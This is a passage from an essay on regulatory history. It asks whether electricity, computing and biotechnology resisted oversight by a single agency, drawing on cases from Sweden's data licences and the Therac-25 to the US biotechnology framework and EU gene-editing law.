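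Politicians were also hostile to the idea of a computing regulator. In the 1990s, members of Congress used "Federal Computer Commission" as an insult against the FCC, and Representative Rick White said in 1995 that there were already too many federal bureaucracies. A bill to create a computing regulator would have had little support.

### The committee that turned down a regulator

The best record of someone considering and rejecting a central regulator concerns personal data. In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) set up an advisory committee on the harm that computer files might cause to the people recorded in them. Willis Ware, a computer specialist at the Rand Corporation, was its chairman by the time it reported. The members included computer scientists, lawyers, state legislators and a trade union official, and they heard more than 100 witnesses.

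HEW's 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed a code of fair information practice. Under the code, no organisation should keep a secret system of personal records. People should be able to find out what a file contains about them, correct it, and stop an organisation from using the information for a new purpose without their consent. Organisations should make sure their data are reliable and guard against misuse.

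The committee then considered who should enforce the code. The strongest option was an independent federal agency that would register or license every automated personal data system and could refuse a licence to any that broke the rules. The committee rejected this partly because a huge number of institutions used such systems, and the systems differed in purpose, complexity, scope and setting. Their possible harms came as much from these differences as from the computer itself. The committee doubted that the country needed an agency large enough to cover them all, or that the public would support one at the time. It also thought licensing would be "extremely complicated, costly, and might uselessly impede desirable applications" of computers.

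The point about harms, that hazards depend on use, was made long before anyone applied it to AI. If the danger of a file depends on whether a hospital or a mail-order company holds it, licensing based mainly on the computer will miss most of the danger. The doubt about public support is a political judgement about 1973. The cost of licensing depends on how an agency does it, which Sweden was about to test.

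The committee preferred to rely on the courts. Its proposed law would let people sue an organisation that broke the code, and violations would also carry criminal penalties. In a footnote, the committee said it was not against regulation in particular fields. Agencies that already oversaw utilities, insurers or hospitals might be the best bodies to apply the code there, and Congress had already taken a similar approach to credit reporting. Another footnote excluded computers that controlled traffic, helped make medical diagnoses or ran power systems, because they did not usually need information about identifiable people. The committee therefore never considered a regulator for computing as a whole.

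Congress turned part of the code into the Privacy Act of 1974, which applies to federal agencies but not to most privately held records. Senator Sam Ervin's early version of the bill would have created a Federal Privacy Board. The Senate passed a version with a permanent commission, but the House bill had none and President Ford opposed the idea. In the final days of the session, the two chambers settled on a temporary commission to study privacy. It recommended a permanent body in 1977, but Congress didn't create one. Later American privacy laws mostly covered individual sectors, with separate rules for health records and for banks.

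The board's defeat is weak evidence about whether it would have worked. Even the Senate's version would mainly have overseen the federal government's own files, a much smaller job than the one the HEW committee had called unmanageable.

### Sweden's licences for computer files

In the same year, Sweden created the kind of agency that the American committee was rejecting. Its Data Act of May 1973 was the first comprehensive data protection law in any country, according to CIPIL, a law centre at Cambridge University. From July, any person, firm or authority that wanted to keep personal data on a computer needed a licence from one body, the Data Inspection Board.

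The Board had to decide whether the file was likely to cause "undue encroachment upon the privacy" of the people in it. It could attach conditions on what the file contained, who could see it, what equipment the keeper used and when the data had to be destroyed. Its inspectors could enter any premises where a computer was processing data. Some of the largest collections did not need a licence because the government or Parliament had ordered them.

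*User Needs and Confidentiality in Sweden* (von Brunken, 1979), a conference paper by a Swedish archivist, reports that the Board had received about 20,000 licence applications by the spring of 1979, roughly 3,500 a year, and had dealt with 18,000 of them. The Board handled 65 per cent by a simplified procedure, so about 6,300 of the completed cases needed closer attention. It charged applicants 315 kronor an hour for the time spent on their cases.

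The HEW committee had predicted something like this, and the Board coped, though slowly. But most of the paperwork seems to have concerned routine files. Social scientists were often in the slower group because they wanted to keep sensitive data for decades and link it to other files. Carl-Gunnar Janson, a dean at Stockholm University, complained that the law had already harmed research and proposed that pure research files should need no licence.

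Sweden relaxed the system in 1982. Under the version in the Data Inspection Board of Sweden's *The Data Act 1973* (1973), a translation that includes amendments up to 1989, each keeper of files needed a single licence. Keepers needed further permission only for riskier files, such as those that covered people's health, criminal convictions or political views, drew data from other files, or covered people with no connection to the keeper. This was a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it meant the Board no longer examined most new files.

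It is hard to tell how much privacy the licences protected. The opposition politician Anders Björck complained in a 1989/90 parliamentary motion that the number of registers kept growing. He claimed in *Personlig integritet i datasamhället* that no other country held so much computerised information on individuals or let so many registers be linked. He was attacking the government, so his assessment was not neutral. Still, a licensing board that approves files one by one has little control over how many there are.

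The internet made the remaining permits almost unworkable, because an ordinary web page that named people could count as a personal file. One Swedish critic, in *The Swedish Data Act is in conflict with freedom of speech*, guessed that more than 99 per cent of the web documents that needed the Board's permission didn't have it. He added that people who asked for permission got into more trouble than those who ignored the law.

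In December 1997 the Swedish government proposed a replacement, the *Personuppgiftslag* (1997), to carry out a 1995 European Union directive. Under the new law, which took effect in 1998, keepers of personal data had general duties, and the Board checked on them afterwards.

### How data protection authorities lasted

The Swedish Board gave up most of its licensing but continued to cover every sector, and its remit expanded to more kinds of records. This counts against the argument that it survived by shrinking, which a defender of the claim that general-purpose technologies resist a single agency might make. The 1973 Act covered personal files on computers in every sector. Its replacement covered all automated processing of personal data and also paper registers. According to an official inquiry by the Swedish Government (2002), the Board was by then supervising the Swedish side of European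 police and border databases as well. The European Court of Human Rights noted in *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden* that the Board's supervision extended to personal data at the signals intelligence agency.

A data protection authority can work across many sectors because it is responsible for one kind of harm. Its inspectors can ask a bank, a hospital and a police force much the same questions about why they hold the data, whether it is accurate, who can see it and when they will delete it. Other agencies still judge whether the bank is solvent and whether the hospital's treatment is safe. This makes the authority a horizontal agency, but it does not meet the definition of single-agency oversight of computing, because most of what computers do involves no personal data and most of the ways they can go wrong have little to do with privacy.

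Other European countries set up similar authorities in the 1970s and 1980s, and all the EU's members now have at least one. Their survival is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because a government can't abolish its authority without breaking EU law. The 1995 directive required each member state to have one, and the General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced it in 2018, still does. A trace of the old licensing also remains, since an organisation must consult the authority before using data in a way that would pose a high risk it can't find a way to reduce.

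### Software inside a radiation machine

Software can also injure people directly, and jurisdiction in those cases usually fell to the agency that already regulated the machine. The best-documented early case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state-owned company, installed five in the United States and six in Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the machines gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

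The Therac-25 could treat a patient with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it hit a target with an electron current about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment, and a filter then evened out and weakened the beam. A turntable put the right parts in place for each treatment. If it was in the wrong position, the patient could receive the beam at close to full strength. Older machines had mechanical interlocks that prevented this, but AECL relied on software for many of these checks, and a single programmer had written that software over several years. AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis because it assumed that testing had dealt with them.

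The first known victim of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by AECL, was treated in Georgia in June 1985. She probably received between 15,000 and 20,000 rads; a normal dose was about 200. AECL's engineers told the hospital's physicist that the overdose he suspected was impossible. The FDA regulated the machine as a medical device, but it didn't learn of the case until after two more accidents in Texas the following year. At the time, the law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. Government auditors later estimated that the FDA heard of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.

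Canada's radiation protection bureau came closer to identifying the problem, and did so sooner. After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, it asked AECL in November to add an independent check on the turntable's position and to make the machine stop completely after certain faults. AECL did neither at the time. Four of the six overdoses came after that request, including the two in Texas, both fatal.

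The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and asked its manufacturer, AECL, for a plan to correct it. After another overdose, in January 1987, the agency told AECL to advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. An FDA division director wrote in an internal memo, which Leveson and Turner quote, that it was "impossible" for the agency to find every way the software could fail. The FDA therefore insisted on hardware that would block the beam if the turntable was in the wrong place, whatever the software did. By July, after five revisions, it had accepted AECL's plan.

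The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine is a good example of what a sector regulator can do. The regulator's staff couldn't vouch for the code, but they knew what the machine must never do to a patient. An older model, the Therac-20, contained one of the same programming errors and hurt nobody, because its mechanical interlocks caught the fault. Leveson and Turner conclude that "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". An inspector who looked only at the shared code would have found the error without knowing that it was harmless in one machine and lethal in the other.

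But an agency with more software specialists would probably have objected to a safety analysis that ignored software errors. Leveson and Turner call the FDA's response impressive, partly because the agency had so little experience with such problems, but patients had died by the time it gained that experience.

In 1990, Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals. The FDA also began to examine how companies developed their software. Its instructions to reviewers called for evidence that a company had addressed potentially hazardous failures, according to *Software and FDA*, an article in the trade magazine MDDI. An FDA study of software-related recalls from 1983 to 1991 traced over 90 per cent of the failures to design errors, generally a failure to validate the software before production, according to *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021), a summary by the law firm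 Mintz.

The FDA tried to write one general policy for medical software but gave up because the number and variety of products were growing too fast. It issued guidance on particular kinds of product instead. Congress later settled part of the question with a law defining which categories of medical software the FDA can regulate, which is listed in *Medical Devices*, a history from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS. Even an agency responsible for just one sector could not write one policy for software, which gives some support to the view that the technology is too varied for a single rule.

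### Aircraft and cars

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new airliner design before it can carry passengers. Since the early 1980s, the agency has accepted a private standard for aircraft software, from an industry body now called RTCA, that calls for stricter checks where a failure would do more harm. The software does not need its own certification separate from the aircraft's.

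The system has a very good record but failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed it climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety assessment. It had all the legal authority it needed, and a separate software agency would also have been tempted to rely on the manufacturer's engineers.

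In the United States, car makers certify that a new model meets the safety standards and can sell it without prior approval. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. When drivers reported in 2009 and 2010 that Toyota cars were accelerating on their own, NHTSA had few software specialists, so it asked NASA engineers to help examine the electronics. The engineers reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic cause. A sector regulator can fill a gap in expertise cheaply by borrowing experts, but only if another agency has them.

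### Cybersecurity as the test

Sector regulators are well placed to handle a security flaw that threatens their own product. In 2015 two researchers showed they could take control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles under NHTSA's supervision. In 2017 the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers that a nearby attacker could have tampered with. Congress gave the FDA clearer powers in December 2022, and makers of internet-connected medical devices must now show how they will find and fix security flaws before they can sell a device. Since January 2025, a separate EU law on digital resilience has applied to banks and insurers and, according to the legal directory Legal 500, to their technology suppliers.

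The arrangement works much less well when no sector is responsible for the flawed product. In October 2016, attackers took over large numbers of home cameras and video recorders that still had their factory passwords. They used the devices to flood Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and cut off Twitter, Netflix and other sites for much of the day. The CPSC deals with injuries, but a hijacked camera doesn't injure its owner, and the people harmed by the attack had never bought one.

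The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) came closest to having statutory authority. It enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and in 2013 it had already used that ban against TRENDnet, which advertised its cameras as secure although strangers could watch their feeds online. But the FTC usually acts after the harm is done, one company at a time, and many of the hijacked cameras came from manufacturers abroad.

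A flaw in shared software is even harder for a single agency to handle. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a fault in Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing. Volunteers maintained it, and companies in every sector had built it into their products, often without knowing. An attacker could use the fault to run commands on someone else's computer. No agency was responsible for Log4j itself. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018, could order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems but could only advise most private companies. The FDA warned makers of medical devices, and the FTC threatened legal action against firms that left their customers exposed.

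This is close to a source hazard, like a fault on the electricity grid. But the grid has a limited number of operators, which an agency can identify and fine. Anyone can write a program and give it away, so a regulator that required a licence for each one would have the same trouble Sweden's Data Inspection Board had with web pages.

The EU has tried another route with its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets basic security requirements for almost all products that contain software and connect to a network or another device. Most of the requirements apply from December 2027. The law largely exempts free software that nobody sells commercially, so companies that build a component like Log4j into their products must check it. National authorities will enforce the rules, as they do for other product safety laws. Even this broad law excludes medical devices, cars and certified aircraft equipment,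 because those already have their own regulators.

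## How did biotechnology come to be divided among existing agencies?

The US Congress came closer to creating a single regulator for biotechnology than it did for electricity or computing. In July 1977 a Senate committee approved a bill to create a national commission that would license every laboratory working with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The bill never became law. In 1986 the White House divided oversight of biotechnology products among existing agencies, which still share it.

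### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

Scientists were the first to warn about the risks of biotechnology. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, fearing that the virus's genes would end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1974 a group of leading researchers, including Berg, asked colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on how to resume.

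They were dealing with a source hazard, so one set of laboratory rules could cover research of every kind.

In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that paid for most of the research, issued guidelines that matched the precautions to the presumed danger of each experiment. *The Biotechnology Revolution and Its Regulatory Evolution* (Hoffmann, 1989) describes the two kinds of barrier they relied on. Physical containment had four levels, from an ordinary laboratory to a building with air locks, where staff used arm-length gloves to handle microbes in sealed cabinets. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that would soon die outside the laboratory, such as strains that needed nutrients rarely found in nature. NIH banned a few kinds of experiment outright, including the release of altered organisms into the environment.

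The guidelines at first bound only institutions that took NIH money, and the only penalty for breaking them was losing that money. Other federal agencies soon applied them to the research they funded. A drug company that paid for its own experiments could ignore them.

### The commission that Congress did not create

Some local governments wanted stricter rules than NIH's. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted all recombinant DNA research in the city. The halt lasted seven months, until the council allowed research that followed the NIH guidelines. Chira, in *Red Tape and DNA*, reports that workers in one Harvard laboratory blamed the halt for letting a team in California beat them to a discovery.

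A committee of federal agencies looked for an existing law that would extend the guidelines to private companies, found none fully suitable, and recommended a new statute. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near consensus that Congress would pass one.

Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, the most ambitious, would have set up an 11-member commission, appointed by the president, to write safety standards, license laboratories and send out inspectors. Six members had to be people who had never worked in biological research. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $10,000 a day, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. The Senate committee expected the commission to need 50 inspectors and to cost less than $4 million in its first year.

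The senators wanted a new body to regulate the research because they thought HEW, the federal health department, had a conflict of interest. HEW included NIH, which financed much of the research. The House bill instead gave the job to HEW, with an advisory committee.

Scientific societies opposed the Senate version. Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University, told Fields, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, that the commission would be an expensive and unnecessary bureaucracy and that the bill gave too much power to people without training in biology. More than two dozen scientific groups agreed on principles for a law. They accepted regulation but wanted HEW to hold the authority, with local safety committees doing most of the work.

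By then there was also less reason to fear the research. Sullivan reports in *Legislating the Laboratories* that about 50 researchers at a June 1977 workshop agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. That summer, 277 scientists at two conferences signed protests against the bills. Sullivan also noticed that some of the people who had raised the alarm in 1974 now almost wished they hadn't.

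The hardest question was whether a federal law should preempt local ones. The genetics department at Stanford University Medical Center (1977) warned Kennedy that without preemption every town could reopen the debate about what was safe. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA and hired a lobbyist to press for preemption. Kennedy thought towns like Cambridge should be free to set stricter rules.

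Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the House subcommittee in charge, thought the bills stalled mostly because members of Congress offered so many amendments on procedure. The House, the Senate and the White House all agreed, he wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, that the safety standards should be NIH's. He described a simpler replacement that would extend the guidelines to everyone for two years and keep a commission, but only to study the subject.

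*Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) counts 14 bills on recombinant DNA between NIH's 1976 guidelines and the end of 1978, none of which became law. In December 1978 NIH relaxed the guidelines and exempted many experiments. Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, hoped in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that nobody would revive the bills, though he had an obvious interest in the outcome.

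The opponents complained about cost, lay control, local bans and exaggerated claims of danger. None of these complaints depended on recombinant DNA having many uses, and in 1977 it had hardly any outside the laboratory. Congress could have put the whole technology under one body then but failed to for ordinary political reasons, so the failure is poor evidence that the technology was hard for a single agency to oversee. However, the proposed commission would have regulated laboratories, and nobody knows how it would have coped once they began to make medicines and crops.

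### What the White House decided in 1986

The first important biotechnology product, human insulin made by engineered bacteria, didn't need a new regulator. The law already required the FDA to check that insulin was safe and effective, and the bacteria were a new way of making it. The FDA approved the product in 1982 after a review of about five months.

Organisms meant to live outdoors were harder to oversee. In the early 1980s NIH began to approve small releases, including a bacterium meant to help protect crops from frost, and opponents sued. Albert Gore, then in Congress, called federal oversight "balkanized", and companies complained that they could not tell which agency to approach. In the spring of 1984 the White House set up an interagency working group to sort this out, which led to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*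 (1986).

The working group first asked whether the laws that covered products of older methods, such as selective breeding and fermentation, would also work for products of genetic engineering. It decided that they mostly would. A few microbial products needed extra requirements, but agencies could impose those under existing laws.

It gave two reasons for not asking Congress for a new statute. The first was that existing laws could protect the public sooner and give companies more certainty. The second was that no single statute seemed workable, because the products "cut across many product uses regulated by different agencies". With the second reason, the officials who had to decide were themselves claiming that general-purpose technologies resist a single agency, and this is the most direct evidence for that claim in the history of the three technologies. But the same officials said they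 wanted to avoid holding back an infant industry, and a new law would have reopened the quarrels of 1977. The breadth of the technology was a real reason for their decision, though probably not the only one.

The next step was to regulate the product and not the process. A product rule applies to what a thing is and how people will use it, regardless of how it was made, so an engineered tomato gets the same scrutiny as any other new tomato with the same properties. This approach assumes that hazards come from the product and its use, not from the technique. A 1987 report by the National Academy of Sciences, which Hoffmann quotes, found no evidence that the techniques carried unique hazards. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was more cautious and warned that almost any organism has a small chance of establishing itself in a new place, with effects that are hard to predict. Both were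 describing use-specific hazards, which depend on the organism and the place.

The officials then assigned each product to the agency that already regulated its use. If two agencies had a claim to a product, one took the lead.

| Product | Main agency | Wording that gives it authority |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines for people and animals | FDA | An article meant to treat disease or affect the body |
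| Most foods | FDA | Food that may injure health |
| Engineered plants | US Department of Agriculture (USDA) | A "plant pest" |
| Meat and poultry | USDA | Meat from listed kinds of animal |
| Microbes that kill pests | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | A substance meant to destroy or repel pests |
| Other engineered microbes, such as those that break down waste | EPA | A "new chemical substance" |

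Oversight of research stayed mostly with the agencies that funded it, although the EPA reviewed commercial field trials of microbes. Lists of dangerous pathogens and checks on synthetic DNA orders, which govern biotechnology's inputs, came later and separately.

The framework was a policy statement and gave no agency any new legal power. A campaign group, the Foundation on Economic Trends, challenged it in court in July 1986 and lost within six months. The judge held that the group had no standing to sue because the framework was not a binding rule (Fogleman 1987, *Regulating Science*).

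### From a review board to a committee

The working group's first proposal, in December 1984, would have bound the agencies together more closely. It called for a scientific advisory committee at each of five agencies, with a Biotechnology Science Board above them. The board would have reviewed the committees' procedures, analysed problems common to all of them and held public discussions. According to Hoffmann, it would have had substantial power to make the agencies consistent.

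Most comments on this plan criticized the two levels of review as cumbersome, and companies worried about another hurdle before they could sell their products. In late 1985 the White House replaced the board with a Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee made up of senior officials from the agencies. The committee could share information, recommend common definitions and point out gaps in knowledge, but it could not supervise anyone. Hoffmann calls it less powerful than the board, and it lasted only until about 1990.

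The companies may have been right that a second level of review was an extra hurdle, since two levels usually take longer than one. But the change also removed the only part of the plan that could have made one agency's review as strict as another's. The final framework called for reviews of "comparable rigor" but left each agency to meet that standard on its own.

One problem with having more than one agency review biotechnology was that companies could choose the one most likely to approve their plans. While an NIH committee was reviewing Agracetus's plan to plant disease-resistant tobacco, the company sent the same plan to the USDA in the hope of a quicker answer, which Fogleman calls forum shopping. Agracetus planted 200 seedlings in Wisconsin in May 1986, in the first authorised field release of an engineered organism in the United States.

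Fogleman also regretted that the framework reduced the role of the NIH committee, which had the most experience reviewing such experiments. One committee member had called the 1984 plan "an 'enormous can of worms'".

### Finding a law that fits

Even before the 1986 framework, it was hard to find a law that clearly covered engineered organisms. In the 1970s HEW considered using its power to control communicable diseases to extend the NIH guidelines to private companies. Its lawyers warned that this might exceed the secretary's authority, since most engineered organisms don't spread disease. After 1986 every agency had a similar problem, because Congress had written none of the laws they relied on with genetic engineering in mind.

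The EPA had to decide when a living microbe was a "new chemical substance". In 1984 it proposed to count any microbe altered by recombinant DNA or a few similar methods. In 1986 it narrowed this to microbes that combined genes from different genera (groups of closely related species), so moving a gene between two species in the same genus did not count. This is partly a process rule, because it depends on how someone made the microbe.

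The first company to use this route notified the EPA in February 1987 of an altered bacterium meant to help alfalfa take nitrogen from the air. The agency approved a field trial in March 1988. By May it had received 16 such notices and refused none. It completed its regulations for engineered microbes in 1997, eleven years after the framework. Until then, it relied heavily on companies to follow its policy voluntarily.

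### One potato, three reviews

A crop that makes its own insecticide falls under all three agencies. Monsanto's NewLeaf potato contained a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* for a protein that kills the Colorado potato beetle. The USDA considered whether the plant could harm other plants or become a weed. The EPA treated the protein as a pesticide and examined its effects on people and wildlife. The FDA considered whether the potato was otherwise as safe to eat as an ordinary one, in a consultation that was voluntary and still is. Monsanto had cleared all three reviews by May 1995.

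Each of the three agencies reviewed different questions, but a company has to prepare three sets of documents, and a late decision from one agency can delay the whole product.

The USDA had the weakest legal basis of the three agencies. Its authority came from a law against plant pests, so it regulated an engineered plant mainly if the developer had used a pest to make it. Many developers did, because the standard way to put genes into a plant was with *Agrobacterium*, a tumour-causing bacterium. Scotts Miracle-Gro instead used a device that shoots DNA-coated metal particles into plant cells, and included no DNA from a pest. In 2011 the USDA decided that its rules did not cover the company's lawn grass, which could survive a common weedkiller. An identical grass made with *Agrobacterium* would have needed the USDA's permission, even though the framework was meant to regulate products rather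 than the process used to make them.

### A fish with no review and a fish that was a drug

GloFish are aquarium zebrafish that glow because they contain a gene from a jellyfish or a coral. They aren't food, a pesticide or a plant pest. A Texas company prepared to sell them in 2003, and that December the FDA announced it saw no clear risk to public health and no reason to regulate them. The fish went on sale without a formal review by any federal agency, though California's own ban on engineered fish kept them out of shops there for years.

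AquAdvantage salmon are Atlantic salmon with a growth-hormone gene from another salmon species and a genetic switch from an eel-like fish, so they produce the hormone all year. They reach market size in roughly half the usual time. AquaBounty, which developed them, applied to the FDA in 1995. The FDA decided that the added DNA was a drug because the legal definition of a drug includes articles meant to affect the structure or function of an animal's body. The same reasoning covers the DNA in GloFish, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the law against them.

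The FDA approved the salmon in November 2015, 20 years after the application. Congress then blocked imports until the government decided how to label the fish, which took until 2019. Americans could first buy it in 2021. AquaBounty closed its fish farms in 2024.

Drug law was an awkward fit for the salmon because it led the FDA to ask whether the inserted DNA was safe for the fish and made them grow faster. Most critics wanted to know what would happen if the fish escaped and bred with wild salmon. A federal judge confirmed in 2019 that the FDA could use its drug powers in this way, but ruled in 2020 that it had not properly assessed the consequences of an escape. Drug law was not the only cause of the long delay, since politics and the company's shortage of money also contributed. But an agency applying a law written for engineered animals would have considered escape from the start.

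### The mosquito that changed agencies

The British company Oxitec alters male *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes, the species that spreads dengue and Zika, so that their offspring die young. Releasing enough of them should shrink the local population. The USDA concluded that it had no authority over the insect because the species mainly threatens people, not livestock. In 2011 the FDA took the case, treating the inserted gene as an animal drug.

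In 2016 the FDA cleared a trial of genetically engineered mosquitoes in the Florida Keys. In October 2017 it announced that mosquitoes intended to reduce mosquito populations were pesticides, which the EPA regulates. The FDA kept responsibility for mosquitoes altered to stop them carrying disease. Two mosquitoes of the same species can therefore have different regulators, depending on their intended use.

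Oxitec applied again, this time to the EPA, with a newer version of the insect. The EPA permitted a trial in May 2020, and the company released its first mosquitoes in Florida in April 2021, about ten years after the FDA had taken the case. The EPA was better suited to the product because it had long experience with insecticides spread over neighbourhoods. The delay came largely from sending the product to the wrong agency first. A single agency could not have made that mistake, though it might have been slow for other reasons.

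### Europe's law for the process

The European Union passed a law specifically for genetically modified organisms in 1990 and replaced it in 2001. The law covers organisms that people have altered in ways that do not happen through mating or natural recombination, so it applied to GloFish without any agency having to decide whether a fish was a drug. Nobody had permission to sell GloFish in the EU, but Dutch inspectors found about 1,400 in aquarium shops in 2006.

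A company that wants to sell an engineered crop as food or animal feed in the EU applies through a national authority. The European Food Safety Authority, created in 2002, assesses the science for all member states. The European Commission then drafts a decision and the member states vote on it. They usually fail to reach the required majority for or against, so the Commission decides. Since 2015 member states have also been able to ban the growing of a crop that the EU has approved, and more than half did so that year.

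The European Union's law on genetic engineering covers the process across sectors, but it leaves most uses with separate regulators. The European Food Safety Authority gives advice but does not issue permits, the European Medicines Agency assesses engineered medicines, and national bodies inspect laboratories.

The chemical company BASF took about as long to get through this system as Oxitec and AquaBounty did in America. It applied in 1996 to grow Amflora, a potato that produced starch for making paper. The Commission approved it in 2010, BASF gave up selling it in Europe in 2012, and an EU court annulled the approval in 2013 because the Commission had skipped a procedural step.

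In a 2017 study, the economists Richard Smart, Matthias Blum and Justus Wesseler found that approval of engineered crops in the EU took an average of 1,763 days, or nearly five years, between 1996 and 2015. In the United States, the average was 1,321 days for crops that began the process before 1998 and 2,467 days, almost seven years, for later ones, so by this measure the American system became slower than the European one.

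American farmers plant engineered seed on more than 90 per cent of their maize, soybean and cotton land. The EU has approved dozens of engineered crops for import, but its farmers can grow only one, a pest-resistant maize approved in 1998.

Neither comparison can show which design is better. The American times start with the first field trial, while the European ones start with the company's application, which may be years after it tested the crop somewhere else. Most European applications ask only for permission to import, which raises fewer environmental questions than growing the crop. Many companies stopped applying to grow crops in Europe, so the average leaves out the slowest and most doubtful cases. The totals also differ partly because American farmers wanted the seed and European voters and governments did not.

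Comparing the two designs requires knowing how many harmful products each system stopped and how many safe ones it kept off the market, as well as how fast it worked. A 2016 National Academies review found no good evidence that engineered crops on the market were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. If neither system has let through a clearly harmful food, it is impossible to tell from their records which is better at catching one.

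### Changes since 2017

In January 2017 the White House published its first full update of the framework in 25 years. It explained which agency handled which product and worked through examples, but it did not change the laws or the division of work.

In 2020 the USDA tried to fix its basis for regulating engineered plants. Its new rule considered a plant's new trait and how that trait worked, whether or not the developer had used a plant pest. It also exempted plants with changes that a conventional breeder could have made. In December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the rule, mainly because the USDA had not properly justified the exemptions. The department went back to its older regulations, under which a few stretches of pest DNA can bring a plant under review. Congress has not passed a better law, so the USDA still has to rely on its interpretation of an old one, which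 courts can reject.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to study competition with China and other security questions. In its April 2025 report, the commission said agencies should offer simpler routes to market and stop regulating familiar products unnecessarily. It also recommended a White House coordination office with a director appointed by the president, but it did not propose a single regulator. Its call for stronger coordination suggests that the weak committee of 1985 had not coordinated the agencies well enough.

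Europe has been moving toward the American approach, although in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants altered by gene editing, which can make small changes at a chosen place in the DNA, were subject to the full law on genetically modified organisms. Older methods that use radiation or chemicals to change a plant's DNA at random remained exempt. A law based on the process used has to distinguish between processes, and this one regulated the more precise method more strictly.

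In June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that gives gene-edited plants a streamlined route to approval (Davies, 2026, *EU passes gene editing regulation*). Plants whose changes could also have come from conventional breeding are exempt from most of the older law, while those with larger changes remain subject to it. The negotiations took more than eight years, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026), although the Commission made its formal proposal only in 2023.

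American agencies still work under the 1986 division. In November 2026, the USDA asked for public comments on a request from Mozza to stop regulating its soybean, which produces mammalian milk proteins (Aidala 2026, *USDA Seeks Public Comment on Petition to Deregulate MF1786-1 Soybean*). The USDA has to decide whether the soybean is a risk to other plants. If the beans got into ordinary soy products, they could endanger people with milk allergies, but the FDA is responsible for food safety.

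## Why does a single agency fit badly, and what does dividing the work cost?

Constitutional limits, market competition and political caution all helped keep electricity, computing and biotechnology from each coming under a single agency, but none of these is evidence that a single agency would have overseen them badly. The case that it would have rests on arguments about differing harms, expertise, existing agencies, conflicting goals and legal definitions.

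### Harms that differ by use

The most familiar argument is that if a technology's danger depends on how it is used, the right rule does too. An agency with one rule for every use will then be too strict for some uses and too lenient for others.

Suppose regulators can set the strictness of a safety rule for electrical goods anywhere from 0 to 10. The best setting is 2 for garden lights, 4 for kitchen appliances and 9 for medical devices. Suppose the loss from a badly set rule is the square of its distance from the best setting, so large errors count for much more than small ones. The best single rule for all three is the average, 5, and the total loss is 9 + 1 + 16 = 26. If three regulators each chose the best setting for one category, the loss would be zero, but the public would have to pay for all three regulators.

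| Arrangement | Loss from poor fit | Total if each regulator costs 10 | Total if each costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator, one rule at 5 | 26 | 36 | 41 |
| Two regulators, rules at 3 and 9 | 2 | 22 | 32 |
| Three regulators, rules at 2, 4 and 9 | 0 | 30 | 45 |
| One regulator, three rules at 2, 4 and 9 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

If each regulator costs 10, the total is 30 for three regulators and 36 for a single regulator, including the loss from its uniform rule. If each costs 15, the totals are 45 and 41, so the single regulator is better. The number of uses alone doesn't determine which arrangement is better, because if the best setting were the same for all three uses, a uniform rule would lose nothing and a single regulator would have the lower total whatever each regulator cost.

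Garden lights and kitchen appliances are similar enough to share a rule, but medical devices need a different one, so two regulators do better than one or three. The United States divides the work somewhat like this. The Consumer Product Safety Commission covers both garden lights and kitchen appliances, and the Food and Drug Administration covers medical devices.

The main objection to the argument is in the last row of the table, where one agency writes three rules, loses nothing and costs the least. Agencies often do this. The FDA, for example, gave up on a general policy for medical software and issued guidance product by product. Differences between uses therefore don't, by themselves, make a single agency a bad fit.

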